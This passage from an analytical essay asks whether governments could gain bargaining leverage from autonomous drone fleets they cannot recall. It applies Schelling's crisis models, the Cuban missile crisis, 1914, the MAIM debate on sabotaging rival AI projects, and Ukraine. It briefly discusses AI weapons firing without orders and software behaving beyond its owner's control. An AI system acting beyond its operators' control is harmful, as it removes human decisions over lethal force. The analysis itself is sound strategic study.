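
A rival can also offer to help a state regain control of a machine, which it can't easily do with a mad leader. The navy's government could propose that both sides move their forces back while engineers from a neutral country restore the recall link. An owner that wanted its drones back would have good reason to accept. A refusal would suggest that the owner found the danger useful, though it would not show whether the danger was real.

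### Allies, the public and commanders

If a state claimed publicly that it could not control its AI forces, the claim would reach its allies as well as the rival navy. Allied ships may use the same strait, and an ally with bases nearby could suffer first if the fighting spread. In 1950 Harry Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out using nuclear weapons in Korea. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, arrived in Washington four days later, and Truman eventually promised to consult Britain before using them. Seitz and Talmadge see a dilemma in such cases. A government that consults its allies lets them weaken the threat and makes it more likely that someone will expose a bluff, but if it doesn't consult them, it can expect them to try to restrain it later.

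A government that says it cannot control its weapons has to explain to its own public why it built them and keeps them at sea. *Madman or Mad Genius*, a set of five survey experiments, offers more support for the madman theory than most research does. It finds that a leader's perceived madness brings limited advantages against foreign adversaries, but also significant domestic political drawbacks that may cancel those advantages. Because the experiments concerned leaders, they don't show whether voters would forgive a faulty machine more readily than an unstable president, or blame the president for the machine.

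Commanders may be the hardest to manage. If they believe that nobody can control the drones, they will want to fit an override, keep their crews away from the drones, or leave the drones in port. An override would make the claim false, and leaving the drones in port would remove the threat. If the commanders know that the claim is a bluff, many people have to keep the secret, and any one of them could reveal it. Officials may also undermine the claim in good faith. In 2017, after Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury," his defence secretary, James Mattis, said in Seoul that the American goal was not war, and Seitz and Talmadge think that such remarks weakened the threat. A defence minister who told parliament that the drones were perfectly safe would similarly weaken a claim that nobody could control them.

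## Whether the risk calms a crisis or invites a first strike

A navy that fears what the drones may do next can keep its distance, which is what their owner is counting on, or it can destroy them. Destroying them would be a failure of crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, distinguishes a narrow meaning of strategic stability, in which no country has an incentive to attempt a disarming nuclear strike, from a broad one, in which nuclear-armed states don't fight each other at all. Uncontrolled forces could improve stability in the broad sense by making clashes rarer, but weaken it in the narrow sense by making each clash more likely to tempt someone into striking first.

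### The calming case

If both governments know that a small clash may escalate beyond their control, both have reason to avoid small clashes. Suppose ships and drones meet 30 times a month in the strait, and each meeting has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to war. The monthly risk is about 3 per cent. Giving the drones more autonomy might double the risk per meeting, but if both sides then kept further apart and met only 10 times a month, the monthly risk would fall to about 2 per cent.

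Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, adds that a danger outside the leaders' control tests their resolve less, so stepping back may do less damage to their reputation and status. In the earlier example, the humiliation of retreating raised the navy's resolve from 2 to 6 per cent and left the drones' owner with no usable level of risk. If the navy's government can say it is moving its ships away from faulty machinery, its resolve may drop back towards 2 per cent.

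That excuse works best when nobody is using the danger as a threat. An admiral can look prudent for leaving a strait full of malfunctioning drones, but he looks beaten if their owner has promised to keep them there until he goes. Tying the danger to a demand, as Schelling's threat requires, removes much of the chance to save face.

Johnson raises the point only as a counterweight to his overall conclusion that, for nuclear-armed states, the dangers of leaving something to chance in AI-enabled warfare rule out any likely bargaining benefit. He argues that leaders overestimate their control over events and tend to see a rival as more centralized and disciplined than it is, so they may well mistake an unordered attack for an ordered one. Machine speed also leaves them less time to notice subtle signals that a rival is holding its fire.

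He admits his argument is mostly deductive, because there is little evidence about nuclear escalation. "Rule out" is therefore too strong, and a government that kept its distance from the danger could still end up better off. But the misreading he describes matters for the argument that the risk calms a crisis, which assumes that both governments see the same danger and blame the same cause.

### The burglar downstairs

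In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could be trapped by their fear of each other's fear. The study, which became chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

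Schelling gave a state a payoff of 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it strikes while its rival holds back, −0.5 if it holds back while its rival strikes, and 0 if both strike at once.

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 1 | −0.5 |
| State strikes | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is best for both, so neither should attack a rival it trusts. Let P be the chance that the rival attacks anyway, because of a mistake, irrationality or a hidden preference for war. Holding back is worth (1 − P) − 0.5P, and striking is worth 0.5(1 − P). These are equal when P is one half, so a state should strike only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to attack.

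This threshold is high because peace is worth twice as much as a successful surprise attack. But in a crisis, peace may mean losing the island. If peace is worth only 0.6, holding back is worth 0.6(1 − P) − 0.5P, and the threshold falls to one in six.

Schelling asked whether the two sides' fears would build on each other, with each side growing more likely to attack because the other was. In this model they don't. Suppose each state knows there is a 20 per cent chance that the other will attack without good reason. Both can see that this is too low to justify a first strike, so neither needs to worry that the other will strike out of fear, and the chance that either attacks stays at 20 per cent.

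Once one side passes the threshold, though, war becomes certain. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the first state will attack without good reason and a 20 per cent chance that the second will. The second state should strike, because 80 is well above 50. The first state has little to fear from an unprovoked attack, but it can work out what its rival will do, so it strikes as well. Both end up with 0. If both had held back, the unreliable state could have expected 0.46 and its rival −0.14, so the state whose forces caused the alarm is the one that loses by it. (Schelling's figures assume that a mistaken attack gains as much as a planned one, which is generous to misfiring drones.)

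Autonomous forces raise P directly, and a long crisis gives them more chances to attack by mistake. In Schelling's version where the two sides take turns, each turn carries a small risk of a mistaken attack, and these risks add up. If the total over the remaining turns would pass the threshold, the first state to move should attack at once, since waiting only exposes it to the risk. With the earlier figures for unwatched drones, the risk of war is 0.2 per cent a day, and the cumulative risk passes one in six after about 91 days. On this logic, a government that expects a four-month standoff and would gain little from peace has a reason to strike in the first week.

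That overstates the motive for attacking the owner's main forces, because Schelling's table describes a surprise attack that could decide a war, while a drone that sinks a ship starts a fight that may spread. The figures suggest that misfiring drones alone should not drive a sensible government to a nuclear first strike during a crisis of ordinary length.

### Fear that grows by degrees

Schelling did find cases in which the two fears reinforce each other. A nervous householder frightens a burglar, whose fright makes the householder more nervous, until somebody fires. The same thing can happen to calm governments that rely on imperfect warning systems. Such a system can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will accept more false alarms, each of which may lead it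 to launch its own forces. Its rival then has more to fear and accepts more false alarms too.

Drone software has a setting of this kind, which is how much evidence of an attack it needs before it fires. Suppose that each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 2 per cent plus half of the other side's chance. Both then settle at 4 per cent. If each side reacts more strongly and adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 20 per cent, and if each adds all of it, the chances never settle. Schelling's condition for a stable outcome has the same form. The two sides' reactions, multiplied together, must come to less than one.

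Both states would do better to make their systems less sensitive. Schelling found that if they were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to have identical systems, they would prefer no warning system at all. He doubted that anyone could enforce such a bargain, because each government can see the other's equipment but not the other's instructions for interpreting its readings. The navy has the same trouble seeing how the drones' owner has set their software.

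As one remedy, he suggested that the richer side pay for a better warning system for the other, since both gain if the poorer side makes fewer mistakes. In the strait, the navy could give the drones' owner a signal that identifies its ships and tell the owner when the ships will turn. This would reduce mistaken attacks but also weaken the owner's threat.

### The drones as a target

Attacking the drones is a smaller step than attacking their owner's nuclear forces. The navy's government had 1 to gain from the island and 49 to lose in a war, so staying at a 3 per cent risk of war was worth −0.5 and leaving was worth 0. It could also destroy the drones. If that carries a risk x of war and otherwise secures the island, it is worth 1 − 50x, which is better than leaving whenever x is below 2 per cent. A threat that makes it too dangerous to stay may therefore lead the navy to leave or to attack,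 depending on how dangerous an attack looks.

The drones are easiest to hit in port, before anyone switches them on, because they sit close together and can't shoot back. But bombing a port means attacking the owner's territory and killing sailors and technicians, which probably carries a risk of war far above 2 per cent. At sea the navy could destroy the drones without killing anyone, but by then they may be ready to fight. An owner that announces when the drones will stop needing approval also tells the navy how long it has to act.

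The navy has even more reason to attack if leaving doesn't end the danger. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, accepts that autonomy may make threats more credible but warns that it may destroy reassurance if a government can't easily take back decisions it has delegated to AI, or if the rival doubts that it can. If 2 of the 3 percentage points of risk remain after the navy leaves, leaving is worth about −1, and attacking the drones is the best choice whenever it carries a risk below 3 per cent.

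### Cutting the drones off from their commanders

A navy that can't find 300 drones may be able to find the data centre that runs their planning software. Autonomous forces may depend on such a centre, or on a few radio relays, and one missile could destroy either. The result would depend on what the owner had programmed the drones to do when they lose contact.

If the drones stop fighting when their data centre is knocked out, one attack disarms the owner. The owner knows this, so it is under pressure to use the drones before it loses them, and the navy can guess that. This is the burglar's problem again, with a data centre in place of the gun. If the drones keep fighting, an attack on the data centre leaves the navy facing weapons that nobody can call off.

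The navy may not know whether the drones would stop if it attacked the data centre, and its doubt gives the owner some protection. Suppose the attack carries a 1 per cent risk of war if the drones stop and an 8 per cent risk if they keep going. If the probability that they keep going is q, the average risk is 1 + 7q per cent. That exceeds the navy's limit of 2 per cent when q is more than one in seven, so a modest suspicion that the drones would fight on is enough to deter this attack.

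Here a lack of control does make a first strike less attractive, but the protection fails if the link goes down for some other reason. A cable may break, a hacker from a third country may shut down the data centre, or the navy may jam the drones' radio links to defend its ships. Johnson also lists false-flag operations among the ways to make a command system fail. A third party that wanted the two states to fight would need to fool only one side's software.

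### Forces that survive an attack

In chapter 10 of his book, Schelling compared an unstable balance to a gunfight in a Western, where either man can kill the other and the one who draws first lives. If both could be sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would have reason to hurry. Forces that can survive a surprise attack give governments that assurance.

Changing his payoff table shows the effect. If the rival's forces would survive a surprise attack, striking first brings 0 instead of 0.5, and the threshold rises from one half to two-thirds. If the state's own forces would survive as well, being struck first also brings 0. Striking is then worth 0 whatever the rival does, and holding back is worth 1 − P, which is never less than 0. The state should hold back even if it thinks the rival is very likely to attack by mistake. Two governments with secure nuclear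 forces could therefore have a frightening number of drone clashes without either gaining from a nuclear first strike.

Larger forces are also harder to destroy in a first strike. In one of Schelling's examples, a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. To leave it with fewer, an attacker needs just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. Schelling used this to argue that larger forces on both sides can be more stable than smaller ones. Several hundred drones scattered among fishing harbours would be hard to eliminate for much the same reason.

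A missile submarine is reassuring because it is hard to find and its crew can wait. Scattered drones are also hard to find, but their owner may have trouble reaching them, and they may attack rather than wait. Dispersing them removes the rival's gain from striking first, but not the danger that made it consider striking. Dispersal also does little to calm a crisis if the drones can threaten the rival's nuclear forces. Schelling argued that weapons built to hunt missiles and bombers give their owner a reason to strike first, while weapons that can hurt only people do not. By that standard, drones that can track submarines are destabilizing even if their software never makes a mistake.

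On the other hand, AI may make hiding easier. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that AI could strengthen military deception and act as a "fog of war machine." An attacker would then be less confident of finding everything it had to destroy, so nuclear deterrence might hold.

### Attacks long before a crisis

Preemption means striking first because an attack seems imminent. A preventive attack comes earlier, sometimes by years, because the rival is growing stronger and will be harder to deal with later. The American air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 were closer to prevention. A government would need years to build a drone fleet that nobody could recall. The fleet would deter nobody until it was built, and rivals could bomb the factory before then.

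The current debate about preventive attack concerns AI development itself. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that no great power would let a rival race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expected other states to sabotage such a project, first covertly, then with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with physical strikes on data centres. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

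MAIM shares some of Schelling's logic, because nobody could be sure that a raid on a data centre would stay limited. However, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that MAIM's central threat is sabotage before the rival succeeds, rather than retaliation after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. MAIM therefore requires governments to be ready to act first, whereas a secure second strike lets them wait.

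Governments would also have to know when to strike. A government might mistake a rival's stockpiling of chips for a national cloud service for a race to superintelligence, or it might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. AI Frontiers notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. It also describes a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack. In Schelling's basic model, such a spiral doesn't make an attack more likely unless one side already has enough reason to strike. But he found that fears can build on each other when warning systems are poor, and chip purchases are a poor way to judge a rival's progress.

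Other critics think the threat is badly specified. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns about advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* that MAIM in its current form falls short of stable deterrence. Its conditions for deterrence include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is clear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

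*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they saw a project as an imminent threat to their survival, so the task is to make that impulse as stable as possible. This is a fair answer to the objection that states could simply decline to make such threats, but it doesn't make it any easier to tell where the red line is.

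Lonergan doubts that states can deter the development of superintelligence. They would struggle to define what they were forbidding or to identify signs that a rival was close, and no threat might be large enough if everyone expected superintelligence to bring an enormous advantage. She thinks threats against data centres, power supplies and chip supplies could still affect a rival's calculations, but finds it easier to imagine deterring particular uses of military AI. The drones in the strait are an example of this easier case, because the navy can see them and can say that it will respond if a ship is sunk.

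Reassuring rivals is the other way to avoid a preventive attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They report wide disagreement about how likely preventive war is, and see two main obstacles to making such a promise credible. A government that gained overwhelming power would have little to fear from breaking the promise, and the officials who made it might change their minds or leave office.

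Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't solve this. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it would spend the money too. Patell and Guest see more potential in penalties that apply only if a government breaks its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. They admit that politicians today would hardly accept such a scheme, and that the United States might take the chips back by force.

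Dissuading rivals from striking first is easier if they are unsure that the danger is real. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI could give one country decisive superiority, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would abuse its position. Multiplied together, these give a 15 per cent chance of American abuse. If the rival would launch a preventive attack only when that chance was above 10 per cent, halving its last estimate would remove the reason to attack, because the total would fall to 7.5 per cent.

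A state that relied on uncontrolled drones for pressure would find this kind of reassurance hard to give. It would have to tell the blockading government both that its drone software may do things no commander ordered and that its more powerful AI systems will always respect other countries' survival. Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals include "active shields," weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Like the drones, a shield might fire without a human decision, but a rival could avoid setting it off by not attacking. The shield would need sensors that rarely mistake something harmless for an attack, and the rival would need some way to check that the shield's owner had not changed the rule.

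## What nuclear crises show, and how far AI forces resemble nuclear ones

No crisis has yet involved drones that their owner could not control, but in several past crises governments lost control of parts of their nuclear forces. The records of those crises offer some evidence on whether leaders used that danger against each other or tried to remove it.

### Cuba in October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October, and on 22 October he announced a naval blockade of weapons shipments, which he called a quarantine. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) recounts that Soviet ships approached the quarantine line and turned back, Soviet crews hurried to finish the missile bases, and more than 100,000 American troops gathered in Florida for a possible invasion. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw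 the missiles. In return, Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy created some of the danger on purpose. Stopping ships could not remove missiles that had already arrived. On the standard account, as Pauly and McDermott describe it, the quarantine put pressure on the Soviets by making it more likely that somebody would fire. The command in charge of American bombers and long-range missiles also went to DEFCON 2, one step below the highest alert. Its commander, General Thomas Power, decided on his own to announce this to his crews over an uncoded radio link so that the Soviets could hear it.

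Neither leader chose the worst dangers, most of which came on 27 October. An American U-2 spy plane got lost near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear-armed missiles went to protect it. The same day, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot, on the orders of local generals who did not have Moscow's permission. The next morning, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa. According to Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a test tape simulating such an attack had confused them just as a real satellite came over the horizon.

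On 27 October, American destroyers also found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Their crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, later recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, before other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Some other Soviet submariners doubt that Savitsky gave such an order. Either way, the submarine surfaced and the Americans let it go.

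Once Kennedy and Khrushchev noticed how much was going wrong, they mostly hurried to reduce the danger. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that if a Soviet missile shot down a U-2, American aircraft would bomb the site that had fired it. When a missile did shoot one down, they first assumed Moscow had ordered it. Johnson expects leaders to make the same mistake about a rival's machines. Kennedy nonetheless put off the strike. The following day Khrushchev complained in a letter that his forces might have mistaken another U-2, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, for a nuclear bomber. Katzenstein concludes that the two men stopped fighting each other and began to fight their shared dread of a nuclear war that neither had ordered.

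They still made some use of the danger. On the evening of 27 October the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, Kennedy told him that some American generals were "itching for a fight" and that the situation might get out of control. This is very close to the threat Schelling had described two years earlier. But Kennedy also offered to remove the missiles from Turkey, which gave Khrushchev a way to end the danger without simply surrendering.

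It is hard to say how much the threat contributed. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles but gained two concessions. He also faced a large American army close to Cuba, so he could have expected to lose the island even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* notes that recent histories tend to treat the outcome as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe rather than an American victory.

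The nuclear torpedo on the Soviet submarine B-59 may have been the most dangerous weapon in the Cuban missile crisis, but it gave Khrushchev no leverage because Kennedy didn't know about it. Most of the world learned of it about forty years later. The American government knew within hours that it had lost a U-2 over Cuba, and that loss affected what both leaders did next. Faults in a drone fleet would likewise give its owner no leverage if nobody had noticed them.

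Schelling was less worried than the people in charge. Katzenstein writes that he was exuberant at the prospect of Khrushchev's humiliation and could not understand the anxiety around Kennedy. When the film director Stanley Kubrick later asked him how a nuclear war might plausibly start, he could not think of a way, even though he had listed accident and misjudgment among the sources of risk. Katzenstein's explanation is that Schelling ultimately thought nuclear wars are caused by decisions, not accidents. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960), Schelling called for forces that could survive an attack and respond with care and control, and would not go off at the first alarm. He thought states could exploit the risk that remained, but he did not recommend building weapons to be unreliable.

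### Berlin in 1961

Kennedy had already faced a similar choice over Berlin. In the summer of 1961, after Khrushchev issued an ultimatum about the city, Schelling wrote the president a briefing paper recommending a limited use of nuclear weapons to make the risk of total war vivid. Katzenstein notes that this could have included a demonstration explosion. Kennedy never acted on the recommendation.

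In October 1961, American and Soviet tanks faced each other for about sixteen hours at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing between East and West Berlin. Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged private messages, and the Soviet tanks backed away a few metres. The American tanks then did the same, and the two sides took turns until all the tanks had gone. Each side could see the other lowering the risk and could stop if the other did. The owner of AI-controlled drones would find it much harder to offer this kind of exchange, since a rival can't see a software setting change.

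### Whether great wars begin by loss of control

Schelling's threat depends on a belief that a great war can start without a government deciding on it, and people who hold this belief usually point to 1914. On the familiar account, railway timetables and mobilization plans forced Europe's leaders into the First World War. Kennedy accepted a version of this account. According to Allison's *Just How Likely Is Another World War?* (2014), he thought about 1914 during the missile crisis and, to avoid repeating its mistakes, several times changed what he was inclined to do.

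The historian Marc Trachtenberg attacked this account in the winter of 1990–91. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article of the same name, begins with his argument. Trachtenberg found little evidence that leaders had lost control in 1914. The German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had stopped trying to keep the peace and let events take their course, which Trachtenberg called an "abdication of control." He thought that strategists had built a general theory of inadvertent war, including the threat that leaves something to chance, largely on a misreading of this one crisis. He also thought the theory was dangerous, because fear of history's judgment helps keep leaders careful, and leaders who can blame impersonal forces feel less of it.

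Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing about Taiwan, similarly think military mishaps can provide a pretext for war but not a cause. H-Diplo reports that Trachtenberg later found leaders in Germany, Russia and France all thinking about war sooner rather than later, which makes 1914 look even less like an accident.

Other scholars disagree with Trachtenberg. Jack Levy and Thomas Christensen debated the article with him in the journal that published it. An essay in The New York Review of Books stresses the interlocking war plans. Austria quarrelled with Serbia in the Balkans, but the first campaign was a German invasion of Belgium a thousand miles away, because German planners feared a war on two fronts and wanted to defeat France first. A 2012 reviewer for H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, also questioned Trachtenberg's tendency to treat leaders as consistent, since leaders often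 react to immediate events.

Trachtenberg and his critics disagree less than they seem to. Even if Bethmann could have stopped the war, the mobilization plans made doing nothing much more dangerous. Autonomous forces could have the same effect, since a government that did nothing for an hour might find that its drones had been fighting the whole time. Software could also start the shooting without any leader giving up on preventing war, which no mobilization plan could do in 1914. But governments would still have to decide to turn a fight between drones and ships into a great war, and on this point Trachtenberg's doubt seems sound. His worry about blame applies even more strongly to AI, because a leader can more easily blame a program that nobody fully understands than a railway timetable.

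### Counting crises

Two statistical studies in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. He counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, for 52 observations. The state with more nuclear weapons achieved its main aims in 14 of 26 cases, or 54 per cent, and the state with fewer did so in 4 of 26, or 15 per cent.

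Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 meant to change another state's behavior. Threats from nuclear states worked about 20 per cent of the time, and threats from other states about 32 per cent. After adjusting for other differences, they found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed. They argue that this is because nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and using them would do the threatener far too much harm.

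The studies' findings differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Kroenig asked which of two nuclear powers gets its way, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons helps a state compel others, including non-nuclear states. Kroenig also counted a state as winning if it kept what it already had, an outcome that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data on compellence leave out. Both findings could therefore be right if nuclear weapons help states resist demands but do little to help them get their own demands met.

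Kroenig's sample is also small. If historians decided that three of the stronger side's 14 wins had gone to the weaker side, the stronger side's win rate would be 42 per cent and the weaker side's 27 per cent, a much smaller gap. Such changes are plausible, because even the Cuban crisis is hard to score once the missiles in Turkey are included. His 52 observations are not independent either, since one side's win is usually the other side's loss.

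His explanation is that a state with a larger arsenal could destroy more of its rival's weapons and would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk. In Powell's formula for resolve, this means a smaller d. Pauly and McDermott compare it to a climber trying to cut the rope before pushing the other climber off, and point out that the knife may be blunt or the other climber may see it coming.

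The Cuban missile crisis fits this explanation poorly. Katzenstein puts the American advantage in nuclear weapons at 17 to 1, which should have stopped Khrushchev from sending the missiles and made Kennedy more willing to attack them. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traces the views of Kennedy's main advisers during the crisis and finds that whether the Soviets could retaliate with nuclear weapons was a crucial predictor of American choices. *The Nuclear Seduction* argues that after about 1960 neither superpower had a usable advantage, and that leaders on both sides sometimes risked devastation regardless of the balance of weapons.

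Neither 2013 study measured whether leaders had raised a risk they could not control, so neither tests Schelling's idea directly. Sechser and Fuhrmann came closer to doing so in later work. According to the roundtable by Hymans and colleagues, they call the idea "the brinkmanship myth," and studies of this kind conclude that such threats are rare because leaders in a crisis try to keep control. Joshua Rovner, another contributor to the roundtable, suspects that these threats neither produce leverage nor cause escalation, because frightened leaders may not notice such subtle signals and because a vague threat suggests that the threatener is not very determined.

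Rovner also doubts that leaders are as ready to escalate as the theory implies. During the first Taiwan Strait crisis, Eisenhower and his secretary of state worried privately about carrying out their own nuclear threats, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev reportedly went pale at estimates of what a nuclear war would do to Europe. Pauly and McDermott replied that they agreed in principle with his reasons for doubting such threats but thought the net effect was still unclear, which seems about right given how few cases exist.

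### Ukraine

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the best recent case, although it fits Schelling's idea only loosely. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (Stein, 2023) describes how Vladimir Putin tried to keep NATO out of the war by creating uncertainty. He ordered his forces into a vaguely described "special regime of combat duty" and warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never seen.

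The United States responded by trying to reduce the uncertainty. President Joe Biden said publicly what he would not do and introduced new kinds of help in small steps, waiting after each to see how Russia reacted. Stein calls this "learning by doing." She found that by 2023 Putin had failed to stop American aid from growing but had limited its scope and slowed its delivery. That is a modest success for Russia, and quite different from making a rival back down.

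Later events fit the same pattern. The United States withheld long-range missiles at first, sent some in 2023, and in November 2024 let Ukraine fire them at targets inside Russia. Putin approved a doctrine that lowered the threshold for nuclear use, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged bombers from Russia's nuclear force. Stein had identified an attack on nuclear forces as one of the clearest limits in Russian doctrine. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon after any of these steps.

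This could mean that the risk was always small, or that taking small steps kept it small. Stein warned that leaders might learn too much from earlier successes, because a step that looks small may cross a line that even the other side's leader has not yet identified. Schelling had the same worry about players of Russian roulette.

As far as outsiders can tell, Putin also kept control of the decision himself. Stein says that Russia only "weakly approximated" a threat that leaves something to chance, and Pauly and McDermott suggest that Russia may have been bad at leaving things to chance. The war is therefore better evidence about vague threats than about forces that might act without orders. But it does suggest who would be tempted to use AI to make threats that leave something to chance. Stein argues that such threats suit a side that fears it is losing, and a government losing a conventional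 war may care less about controlling its AI forces.

### What eighty years without nuclear war can prove

Every nuclear crisis so far has ended without nuclear war, so those are the only crises historians can study. If Orlov's memory is right, an officer calmed Savitsky, but historians can't rerun that afternoon to see how often someone would have calmed him.

The long peace is weak evidence about the size of the risk of nuclear war. Katzenstein cites the forecaster Nate Silver's assumption that the chance of a large nuclear war may be about 0.35 per cent a year. At that rate, the world had about a 76 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty years. At 1 per cent a year, the chance was about 45 per cent, and at 2 per cent about 20 per cent. The record makes the highest rate look unlikely, but it can't rule it out.

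Leaders' motives are also uncertain. Kennedy and Khrushchev both had reasons to present themselves afterwards as calm and responsible. Much of what historians know about the submarines comes from memories the crews recorded decades later. The most useful cases are those where a document from the time records the threat, as Dobrynin's cable does.

### Nuclear brinkmanship and the AI version

The table compares these crises with a dispute like the one in the strait, where the drones have no control over nuclear weapons.

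| | Nuclear crises | AI forces |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Alerts, false warnings, crews and commanders acting without orders | Faulty software, machines reacting to each other, goals that a system has learned |
| Speed | Days for the crisis, minutes to judge a missile warning | Possibly seconds for a clash, with hours or days for governments to respond |
| What the rival can see | Ships, bombers and radio traffic, but not a captain's state of mind | Numbers and movements, but not autonomy settings or learned behavior |
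| Switching it off | An order that trained crews can obey, if it reaches them | A recall that works only if the link survives and the software obeys |
| Damage threatened | Destruction of both countries | A ship or base at first, and more if governments escalate |
| Who else is exposed | Allies, neutral countries and eventually most of the world | Nearby shipping and neighbouring states, and the world if nuclear war follows |
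| Experience | About eighty years, including several serious crises | No known crisis between states in which uncontrolled AI was the main danger |

Speed matters most between the first incident and the first human decision. Kennedy's advisers had a rule that the United States would bomb a Soviet missile site if the Soviets shot down a U-2, but Kennedy didn't follow it when that happened. If they had written the rule into software able to launch the strike, American aircraft would probably have bombed the site that afternoon and killed the soldiers there. The shootdown was unauthorized, so both leaders would then have been responding to attacks that neither had ordered.

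The officers on B-59 could also disagree with one another. Three hundred copies of the same program share the same flaws, so they can't check one another in that way. Designers could add a second, independently built program with the power to veto an attack, but a government that wanted its forces to be frightening would have less reason to pay for one.

Drones do less damage than nuclear weapons, which makes them easier to use as pressure but may also make that pressure weaker. Rovner notes that leaders who are aggressive with conventional weapons become surprisingly cautious when nuclear weapons are involved. In March 2023 a Russian fighter brought down an American drone over the Black Sea. Schelling had called the buzzing of aircraft the purest real example of a threat that leaves something to chance, but this collision killed nobody and led to no serious escalation. Leaders may treat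 incidents with armed drones as conventional war, where they are used to taking risks, and recognize the nuclear danger too late for it to restrain them.

A rival also knows much less about the other side's AI than about its missiles. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* points out that AI capabilities are hard to measure and change extremely fast. A missile that an inspector counted last year has probably changed little since, but the drones' software may have changed in the past week, and their owner may not know everything the update did.

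Experience could narrow some of these differences. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as people learn more about the systems. The nuclear powers learned partly from crises that frightened them. The missile crisis showed Washington and Moscow how much pressure an uncontrolled danger could create, and they spent the following years trying to control it. They set up a direct communications link in 1963, and Stein describes how they went on to develop tacit rules for their rivalry and sign arms control agreements.

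The Soviet Union later built a nearly automatic retaliation system, known as Perimeter or the Dead Hand. It could help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the leadership, though accounts generally agree that a small crew of officers still had a part in the decision. War on the Rocks suggests that such automation might be stabilizing because a rival has less reason to attempt a surprise attack if it expects retaliation anyway. But the Soviet government kept the system secret during the Cold War, so it could hardly deter the Americans. It could still reassure Soviet leaders that they did not need to rush to launch on an uncertain warning, which would have made an accidental war less likely.

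## What surveys and wargames with people have found

Researchers can put hundreds of people through the same invented crisis and change one detail for some of them, which isn't possible with a historical case like the B-59 incident. The experiments closest to the AI version of Schelling's threat concern nuclear weapons that a computer would launch.

### Nuclear threats that a computer would carry out

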